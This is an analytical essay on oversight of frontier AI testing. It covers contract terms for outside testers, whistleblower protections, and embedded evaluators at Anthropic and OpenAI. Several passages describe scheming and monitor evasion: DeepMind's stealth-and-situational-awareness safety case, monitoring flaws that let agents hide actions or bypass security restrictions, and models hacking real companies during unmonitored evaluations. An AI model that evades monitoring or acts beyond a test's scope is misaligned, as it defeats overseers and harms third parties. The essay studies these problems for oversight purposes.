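Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then asked every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices. Testers should block internet access by default and verify the block before every evaluation. They should confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and monitor each run so that a breach ends it and alerts a person. Outside testing has since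 resumed under these practices, which Anthropic later described as requirements.

These are sensible rules for running a test, and together they would probably have prevented the incidents. But in its post, Anthropic did not include any contract wording or say which of its employees must check the partner's set-up or whom a worried tester should call. The other companies gave less detail. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees on scope, stop conditions and escalation with outside testers. Google worked with its partner to change the partner's testing processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its clients, and to recheck invented names before every run.

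### Raters and moderators

Data raters, who score a model's answers, and content moderators, who review what users post, are often among the first to see a fault because they read so much material. But they often answer to a supervisor at a contractor and have no contact with the client's safety team, whereas testing firms at least talk to the client's engineers.

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that people rating answers from Google's Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic could no longer skip questions outside their expertise. A new rule told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the knowledge. Raters worried that people without medical training would now judge answers about rare diseases. Google replied that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms and that raters also assessed things like style and format. That makes the rule less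 alarming, but Google didn't say in its reply who reads the notes. Raters who doubted their judgement could once keep a bad rating out of the data by skipping the question, but now their doubt matters only if someone acts on the note.

In May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers for the contractor Appen, wrote to Congress that raters had to work so fast that Google's Bard could become a dangerous product. Bloomberg reported in July that some raters had as little as three minutes to check an answer. Google said that its suppliers employed these workers and set their working conditions. That is a normal answer to a complaint about pay, but Stackhouse was also describing a possible fault in Google's product, which Appen could not fix.

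Confidentiality agreements make it harder for workers to report problems outside the company. In 2019 three former Facebook moderators in Tampa, Florida, broke theirs to tell The Verge about conditions at Cognizant, the contractor that had employed them. Facebook has defended such agreements as protection for moderators against angry users. That aim is legitimate, but an agreement can keep moderators' names from the public and still allow them to report problems to Facebook.

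Another contractor ended a project because its workers raised concerns. In early 2022 Sama, a firm with staff in Kenya, was collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under American law. Sama told TIME that its East African team had immediately raised concerns with executives, and that it then cancelled the project and gave notice that it would end its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI said it had never wanted the illegal images and blamed a miscommunication. Because of Sama's decision, some workers lost their jobs and others moved to lower-paid work.

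These accounts show that a client can lose useful warnings by treating everything a contractor's worker says as the contractor's business. They don't show how often contractors ignore concerns, because they come mostly from journalists, and workers whose managers fixed a problem have little reason to call a reporter. They also don't show that a better channel would have changed a particular model.

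### What to put in the contract

Each contract needs an owner at the client, one named employee who is responsible for the contractor's work and has the authority to change it. OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's test in India by chance, and a client can miss a contractor's mistake just as easily if everyone assumes somebody else is checking. In a test like Irregular's, the owner would compare the model's instructions with the network settings, confirm that the contractor had tried the connection, and sign the result before the first run. These checks might take half a day out of a three-day test, so the client should allow four days.

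The contractor also needs the right to stop work without a penalty. Any tester should be able to pause a run, and her managers should not be able to restart it until the client's owner has spoken to her directly. Under this rule, Boisjoly would have spoken to NASA himself after Thiokol's private discussion, before NASA accepted the new recommendation. Some stops will be unnecessary. If a testing firm stops four times a year for two days each, and each day costs the client $20,000, the rule costs the client $160,000 a year, which it can reduce by answering faster.

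Direct access to the client's safety team would help raters most, because their concerns otherwise pass through a supervisor whose own targets depend on speed. A short form that goes to both companies at once is enough. If 2,000 raters each send one report a month and a first reading takes five minutes, reading them all takes about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job. Most reports will concern known faults or unclear instructions, but the person reading them can watch for several raters reporting the same strange answer. That person should also tell raters what happened to their reports, or they will stop sending them.

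A testing firm's pay should not depend on a favourable result or the launch date. After the Challenger accident, the House science committee found that NASA's contract incentives put most emphasis on cost and schedule and did too little to promote safety. A client can still refuse to pay for careless work, as long as someone other than the product team judges its quality. Renewal is harder to handle, because a firm that expects another contract will want to please whoever awards it. The safety team should therefore choose the testing firm, and a contract of two or three years would reduce the firm's risk of losing work over a single unwelcome report.

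Contractors' workers also need protection when they report safety problems. The confidentiality clause should let them report to the client's safety team and, where the law allows it, to a regulator. The contract should also forbid the contractor to dismiss or reassign anyone for making a report, and let the client check the reason if a worker who made one leaves the project soon afterwards. The 2024 expert panel's findings at Boeing suggest checking that worker's pay as well. These terms don't guarantee anyone a job if the client cancels the whole project, as Sama's workers found, so the client could agree to pay the affected staff for a few months.

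The incidents at Irregular suggest a further contract term, because a fault in one client's test may affect all the other clients' tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the incidents, recommends that the contractor keep a dated record of each run, including the test environment's version and network settings. The contractor would have to notify every client whose tests used a faulty set-up, even if it found the fault while working for another client, and identify the affected runs on request. The notice need not name the other client. With such records, Anthropic might have found its January incident in July, because Irregular could have listed every run with an open connection.

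## Protecting employees who raise a concern

A developer's own engineers can usually find the person who decides about a problem, though a contractor's testers often can't. But that person may have already said no, or may have caused the problem. The engineer then needs a way to raise the concern without going through the people she disagrees with. Employees use this channel only when the normal review has failed, so a company can go for years without noticing that the channel has stopped working.

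### From a report to an outside authority

Suppose an engineer finds that nobody is watching which websites a new model visits during a test, and her manager tells her to raise it again after the launch. Many people in her position would not report the problem to anyone else. She may not know whom to tell, or she may think that her confidentiality agreement forbids it or that complaining will hurt her chances of promotion.

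If an employee reports a concern in writing, someone outside her line of management should log the report and confirm the date it arrived. This fails when reports go to a shared inbox that nobody reads, or to a manager who treats them as private conversations.

Someone then has to check whether she is right. That person must understand the test, have access to its logs and have no stake in the launch date. A company can easily compromise the check by forwarding her report to the manager she complained about, on the grounds that he knows the system best.

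The engineer should get a written answer, with reasons, before the launch, and it should address the concern she raised. If she wrote that nobody was watching the model and is told only that the launch date can't move, she still doesn't know whether it is safe to run the test unwatched.

A written answer gives the employee something to appeal. The board's safety committee should read her original report, because a summary by the executives who rejected it will probably argue their side. The committee also has to meet before the launch for the appeal to be of any use.

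An employee's last resort is to report her concern to an authority outside the company, such as a regulator or an attorney general. That won't help if no authority is in charge of regulating the danger, or if the law protects only employees who report lawbreaking and the company has broken no law.

Assessing employees' reports takes little staff time. If one in a hundred employees at a company of 5,000 files a report each year, and each report takes three days to assess, the total is 150 working days a year, less than one full-time job. Most of the reports will probably turn out to be mistaken or minor, but the assessor still has to read each one carefully.

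### The warnings about unmonitored tests

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, September 2026). According to the full article, which DT Next carried, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly.

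The reporters saw the messages, which are better evidence than memories because the employees wrote them before anyone knew what would happen. But the article doesn't name the executives who replied, date the messages or identify the tests. The employees are the only source for the claim that nothing changed afterwards. The New York Times also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took any security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. His statements do not contradict the account of the e-mails.

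The executives answered the employees, so "ignored" is not quite the right word. If the executives understood the risk and had the authority to accept it, they overrode the concern. But according to the published account, they gave only a reason for hurrying, and nobody without a stake in the release date seems to have checked whether the employees were right.

Nobody knows whether heeding the warnings would have prevented the later incidents. OpenAI's October replay suggests that monitoring the evaluations could have helped. But staff let the evaluation continue after the alert in June, so more monitoring in the spring might only have produced more alerts for people to dismiss. It is also unclear how many other warnings the executives received that came to nothing, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable their reply was at the time.

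Such warnings deserve a proper answer even without the benefit of hindsight, though. An assessor who looked into the e-mails would soon have discovered that OpenAI had left these evaluations out of its usual monitoring. Someone would then have had to defend the exception or remove it.

Outside researchers described a similar reception. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, said his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. His friends helped, but a new employee has fewer friends to call, so a company should test its reporting channel by sending a report from someone its staff don't know.

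### A formal right to disagree at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets employees and contractors who think it has taken the wrong position on a safety matter submit a "differing professional opinion". A three-person panel that had no part in the original decision examines the opinion, and one member comes from a list the submitter proposes. The head of the responsible office reads the panel's report and answers in writing. A submitter who still disagrees can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, and in some cases to the commissioners. A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, lets employees attach an objection to a document before the agency adopts it.

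Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, submitted a differing opinion in 2013. New research on nearby faults suggested that an earthquake could shake the plant harder than its licence accounted for. Peck argued that the reactors should not run until the operator had shown they could withstand that shaking. The panel and the head of the office disagreed with him, and the executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014.

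Peck lost, but people who had not made the original decision examined his argument, and the case file became public. OpenAI's two employees, by contrast, apparently got a reply about the schedule. But the NRC's procedure would be far too slow for an AI company whose test lasts a week. Peck's case took more than a year, and the reactors ran throughout.

It is also hard to tell how well the procedure works in general. The NRC publishes a closed case only if the employee wants it to, so the public files may not be typical. Employees seem to submit only a handful of opinions a year, which could mean that they settle most disagreements informally or that they fear for their careers. Finding out would require comparing the later promotions and appraisals of people who submitted an opinion with those of similar colleagues. The NRC also has no product to sell, so its managers can tolerate dissent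 more easily than managers at an AI company can.

An AI company could still copy the panel. Letting the employee propose one member takes little effort and makes it harder for managers to pick three people who already agree with them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A careful procedure does little good if employees are afraid to use it. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had pushed inside the company for monitorability, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing, mainly by reading its chain of thought. Korbak was also METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation.

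On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI then started a leak investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes how security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

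The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express quoted at length. The table adds what each side told the Journal.

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI | Where that leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
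| Reason for the dismissals | They acted in good faith and within the norms of the time, and never got a written explanation | They broke "clear policies" on sensitive information, and the breach of trust went beyond what the letter describes | Disputed, and OpenAI's statement gives no details |
| The leak to The Information | They were not the source and don't know who was | It suspected them during the investigation, but its statement doesn't mention the leak | The source is unknown, and Greenblatt also denies it |
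| Contact with outside researchers | It was part of their jobs, and Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt | Signal was not an approved channel, though using it was not the only reason | They agree that some of the contact took place on Signal, but not on whether the rules were clear |
| An executive's e-mail | Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not a problem | It is unclear what OpenAI objected to |
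| Outside assessors | OpenAI must not use the dismissals as a pretext for giving assessors less access | It is finalising contracts and remains committed to embedding assessors | They agree on the aim |
| Monitorability | OpenAI should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further | Preserving it needs an industry-wide commitment that includes OpenAI | They agree that it matters, but OpenAI did not promise to stop on its own |
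| Effect on colleagues | Staff are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders | It encourages debate and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | Disputed, with no independent survey of staff |

OpenAI has good reason to keep its model designs secret. The Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of someone accused of bugging sensitive discussions at the company. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect conversations if a phone is lost. But they also destroy the record that could show whether anyone passed on a secret, which in this case deprived the researchers of evidence that might have cleared them.

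The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have had a clear written rule about approved channels while its staff routinely talked to outsiders on Signal, which would be ordinary decoupling. The researchers wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time", which makes some confusion likely. When a company suddenly enforces a rule that many people have been breaking, it is hard to tell whether the company has become stricter or has found an excuse to get rid of certain people. The best test would be whether other employees used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs.

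Balesni seems unsure whether the dismissals were retaliation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he half hoped they were the result of "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". The same report quoted OpenAI as saying that it had found a "pattern of misconduct", but OpenAI gave no public details. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the dismissals were retaliatory or justified.

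### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

Dismissing an employee who raised a concern can silence her colleagues even if the company had a good reason. They know that she criticised the company and then lost her job, but they usually can't see the evidence against her. The company may be right to keep that evidence private, for her sake as well as its own.

Even a small rise in the perceived risk of dismissal can discourage people with a lot to lose from speaking up. Suppose an engineer would forfeit $2 million in unvested shares if the company dismissed her. If she thinks that raising a concern carries a 1 per cent risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $20,000. If three dismissals lead her to put the risk at 5 per cent, her expected loss rises to $100,000, while the benefit of speaking up still goes mostly to strangers. She may well leave it to somebody else to report the problem.

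Unclear rules make this worse because cautious people avoid anything that might be forbidden. An engineer who doesn't know whether she may message an outside assessor will probably not do so, even about things the company wants the assessor to know. Responding to the Journal's report, Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. Asking to see personal phones adds another fear, because the same phone may hold messages to a lawyer or a regulator.

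Earlier disputes at OpenAI also affect how staff interpret a new one. The company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her concerns were unrelated to her dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Each of these explanations may be true, but employees who can't check them will still notice that the people who left had disagreed with management.

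A company can reduce the damage by having someone outside management review the case before it dismisses anyone who has formally raised a safety concern in the past year. A lawyer who reports to the directors' safety committee could do this in five working days. The lawyer would look at the evidence and at how the company had treated others who did the same thing. The employee would get written reasons and a chance to answer them. If the company suspects a leak, it can suspend the employee's access during the review.

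Some employees who expect to lose their jobs will probably file a concern to protect themselves, but the review delays a justified dismissal by only a week. It also benefits the company, which could then tell its staff that someone independent had seen the evidence and agreed with the dismissal.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms in 2024

Companies can also silence former employees, as OpenAI's departing staff learned in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Vested equity is pay the employee has already earned, so the threat was unusually harsh. OpenAI backed down after press coverage in May. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it.

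Even if OpenAI never enforced the terms, as Altman said, the threat could still keep people quiet, because those who signed had no way of knowing that it would not be carried out. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements and to set up an anonymous way to report risks to directors, regulators and an independent organisation. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

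### What the law protects

California and the European Union now protect some of these reports, and a bill in Congress would protect more. The three differ most on who may report and whether the company must have broken a law.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Whom it protects | Which reports it protects | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | No |
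| EU whistleblower directive, as applied by the AI Act | Applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes, including the staff of contractors and suppliers |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill before the Senate | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI | Independent contractors, but with gaps for testing firms' staff |

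SB 53 is the narrowest of the three. It probably covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not cover an engineer who works on ChatGPT's memory and comes across the same danger. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics wanted. A "catastrophic" risk means, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage in a single incident. An employee who warns that a test lacks monitoring may struggle to show that she reasonably expected harm on that scale. She may do better to argue that the company broke its own published safety framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs.

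SB 53 usefully requires large developers to give covered employees a channel for anonymous reports, update them monthly on the investigation, and brief officers and directors on reports at least quarterly. The two OpenAI employees could have used such a channel if their jobs and their concern had qualified.

The EU directive protects many more people, including data raters who work for contractors. Companies must confirm receipt of an internal report within seven days and say within three months what they have done about it. If the company and the authorities fail to act, or the danger to the public is imminent, the directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. But for the AI Act, it protects only reports of breaches, so it doesn't cover someone who reports a new danger that no rule addresses. Someone employed in California would also struggle to enforce European rights against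 an American employer.

The federal bill would explicitly cover reports of dangers even if those dangers aren't illegal. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate with senators from both parties. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or act. An employee who won her case would get her job back and double her lost pay, and no contract could take these rights away. The bill borrows its burden of proof from aviation law. The employee would have to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

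Under that rule, if the three researchers had made a protected report and filed a complaint, OpenAI would have had to show its evidence to the Department of Labor or a court. The concerns they raised inside the company about model design might have qualified as protected reports, but their conversations with Greenblatt probably would not have, since he was neither their supervisor nor a public authority.

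The bill would only partly protect staff of outside testing firms. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by campaigners who support the bill, notes that these testers have no employment relationship with the developer. The bill would apparently stop a testing firm from punishing an employee for reporting the developer to a regulator, but it would not stop the developer from dropping the firm. It also doesn't clearly protect a tester who reports a danger to the developer's safety team, because the internal reports it lists are those made to the tester's own employer. Contractors' workers would therefore still need contract terms that let them report to the client, even if the bill became law.

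Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The executives who told OpenAI's employees that the tests had to go on, for example, could argue that they had responded. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, which seems right, since an employee should not have to judge the quality of a response before she knows whether the law protects her. They also want the bill to mention equity, because double pay may be far less than the value of an engineer's unvested shares, and to protect workers whose visas depend on their employer.

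Twenty-two groups have written in support of the bill to the chairman of the health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has Democratic sponsors, but its main author will no longer be in the majority.

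These laws mainly punish retaliation. They do little to make a company act on a warning, and their deadlines are long for an industry in which a test may last a week. Under SB 53, a developer could finish such a test and launch the model before it owed the employee her first monthly update. A company should therefore set much shorter deadlines. For a test that is already running, it could give an independent assessor one working day to answer, and pause the test if the assessor doesn't. For a planned launch, ten working days would usually be enough for the assessor, with two more for the directors' committee to hear an appeal before the launch.

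## Giving outside assessors and regulators real access

An employee who takes a concern outside the company risks her job, and she can report only what she has seen. A company can instead let outsiders inspect its work directly. An embedded assessor is an employee of an outside organisation who works inside a developer to check its safety claims. Her promotion doesn't depend on the launch, and she may doubt things that everyone at the developer takes for granted. OpenAI has given a similar reason for using outside testers, describing them as "additional protections against self-confirmation".

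### What six outsiders found in Google DeepMind's argument

Outside reviewers can find real faults even when they have very little access. Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each spending about one day a week on it for three months. They relied on published documents, apart from a clarification of the main claim at the start and the company's comments on a draft near the end.

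In its safety case, DeepMind first claimed that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly knowing what it is and the circumstances it is running in. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both steps are right, the model can't cause severe harm in this way.

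*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* used two accidents to challenge the first step. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past ordinary controls and reached an important system without any stealth. A model that could make such a change could be dangerous even if it were proven to be bad at hiding.

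A model that meant harm could presumably submit one bad change that looked like a mistake, so these accidents are relevant even though DeepMind could reply that its safety case concerned deliberate harm. DeepMind also claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an intuitive comparison.

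The reviewers found other gaps. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so they had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The safety case covered internal deployment, but it was unclear whether that meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also hadn't specified what would invalidate the argument. This is a problem because some of the abilities that would undermine it also make a model more useful, so developers want them.

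Some of these gaps may exist only in the published version. DeepMind may have kept a full analysis of the hazards private, and the reviewers couldn't check. An assessor inside the company could have asked, and also found out from whoever approved the release whether the safety case had influenced the decision.

### What makes access real

Outside evaluators often work with little time and limited access to models and information, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). More access to the model would only partly solve this. Before the Hugging Face incident, an assessor who tested OpenAI's models would have learned that they were good at hacking. But she would have needed a list of the monitored runs, or the e-mails from the two employees who had complained, to learn that nobody was properly monitoring the hacking tests.

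An assessor therefore needs access to documents, internal messages and staff, as well as to the model. Drafts and internal criticism are especially useful. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received an unredacted draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams. With such a draft, an assessor can compare insiders' objections with what the company published. At Google, an assessor with this access might have noticed that reviewers had called Bard unready.

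An outside assessor also has to choose some of the questions herself, because a company that chooses them all can keep her away from its weak points without refusing a request. She should be able to publish without the company's approval, although the company can reasonably remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The company should not control her pay or be able to remove her over an unwelcome finding. It should also have to answer her findings in writing by a fixed date, because otherwise it can acknowledge a serious finding and change nothing.

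Companies do have reason to worry that an assessor could take their secrets to a rival or have them stolen. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A company can reduce this risk by making assessors work on the company's computers, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

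### METR's access at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies in a September 2026 essay. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

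Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

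Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter a lot, because the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had worried about designs that hide a model's reasoning. METR can still measure how much of a model's reasoning is readable, but it may have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the next design will change.

METR is so far the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic is creating three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit at this level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anyone reading an outside review of Anthropic should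 first check which level of access the reviewers had.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, and that six people with an employee's access also get an employee's overwhelming volume of documents. He would still rather have the arrangement than not. The comparison is also weak because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

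METR has at least worked quickly. By 5 November it had published reviews of two sections of the August risk report, one on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and one on automated research.

### OpenAI's pilot in the summer

OpenAI had earlier given outsiders access on tighter terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

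Two people found serious flaws in OpenAI's systems in three weeks. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another potentially let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with all the user's permissions. METR announced in March that one of its employees had also found several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring.

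OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary of it. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors, METR and Redwood, couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. Some secrecy is sensible while a flaw is unfixed, because describing it could help an attacker or even a misbehaving model. That reason is weaker once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. They could have done so if OpenAI had invited the same two researchers back for a few days.

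### Altman's promise and the November programme

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes much of the company's post and the assessors' statements.

Apollo Research will place a team of six in OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check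 whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

These are useful subjects, and the assessors get more than outside testers usually do, including source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. But they don't have the access that employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, adds that Apollo may speak freely only to employees on an approved list. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

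This rule would discourage the people an assessor most needs to hear from. An engineer who thinks her manager is hiding a failed test may not want the company to learn that she has contacted the assessors.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. A fair reason for this is that employees can be wrong and a published rumour is hard to correct. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

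Critics thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called it an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another dismissed researcher, recalled that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly but got a narrower assignment, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

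Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But Apollo also believes that a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has, including to records the developer might prefer to hide, the Italian site TecnoAndroid reported in *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

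On any ordinary reading, OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised, because an employee can read internal messages and talk to colleagues without asking. The lack of standards explains why the details took time, but not why OpenAI settled on less access than Anthropic had announced a month earlier. The programme is still much better than a few days of testing before a launch.

thezvi's most serious criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A second assessment by Transluce might come close. The two organisations intend it to last about eight weeks in early 2027 and to include information on how test results influence release decisions. Until they sign an agreement, it remains only an intention.

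| Point | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | OpenAI's programme, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and documents | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal code and documentation, under escort | Selected models, data and records for each agreed assessment |
| Staff and internal messages | Staff encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Some technical staff | Approved staff, with others on request, and no Slack |
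| Choice of questions | Broad, covering risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI's monitoring system | An agreed scope for each organisation, with METR setting its own priorities within one training run |
| Publication | No veto, and redactions that METR can publicly dispute | A broad summary, with redactions the assessors couldn't independently disclose | Findings after redaction, but nothing from Transluce on models used only internally |
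| Selection and payment | Anthropic chose METR, and evaluators should not take its money | OpenAI agreed to the pilot, payment unclear | OpenAI chose all four, payment unclear |
| Duty to respond | None announced | None announced, though OpenAI reported repairs | None announced |

### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

Under Anthropic's arrangement, evaluators are supposed to be independent of the developer, for example by owning no shares in it and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can afford to go without developer funding because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But even a financially independent assessor still needs the company's permission to get access.

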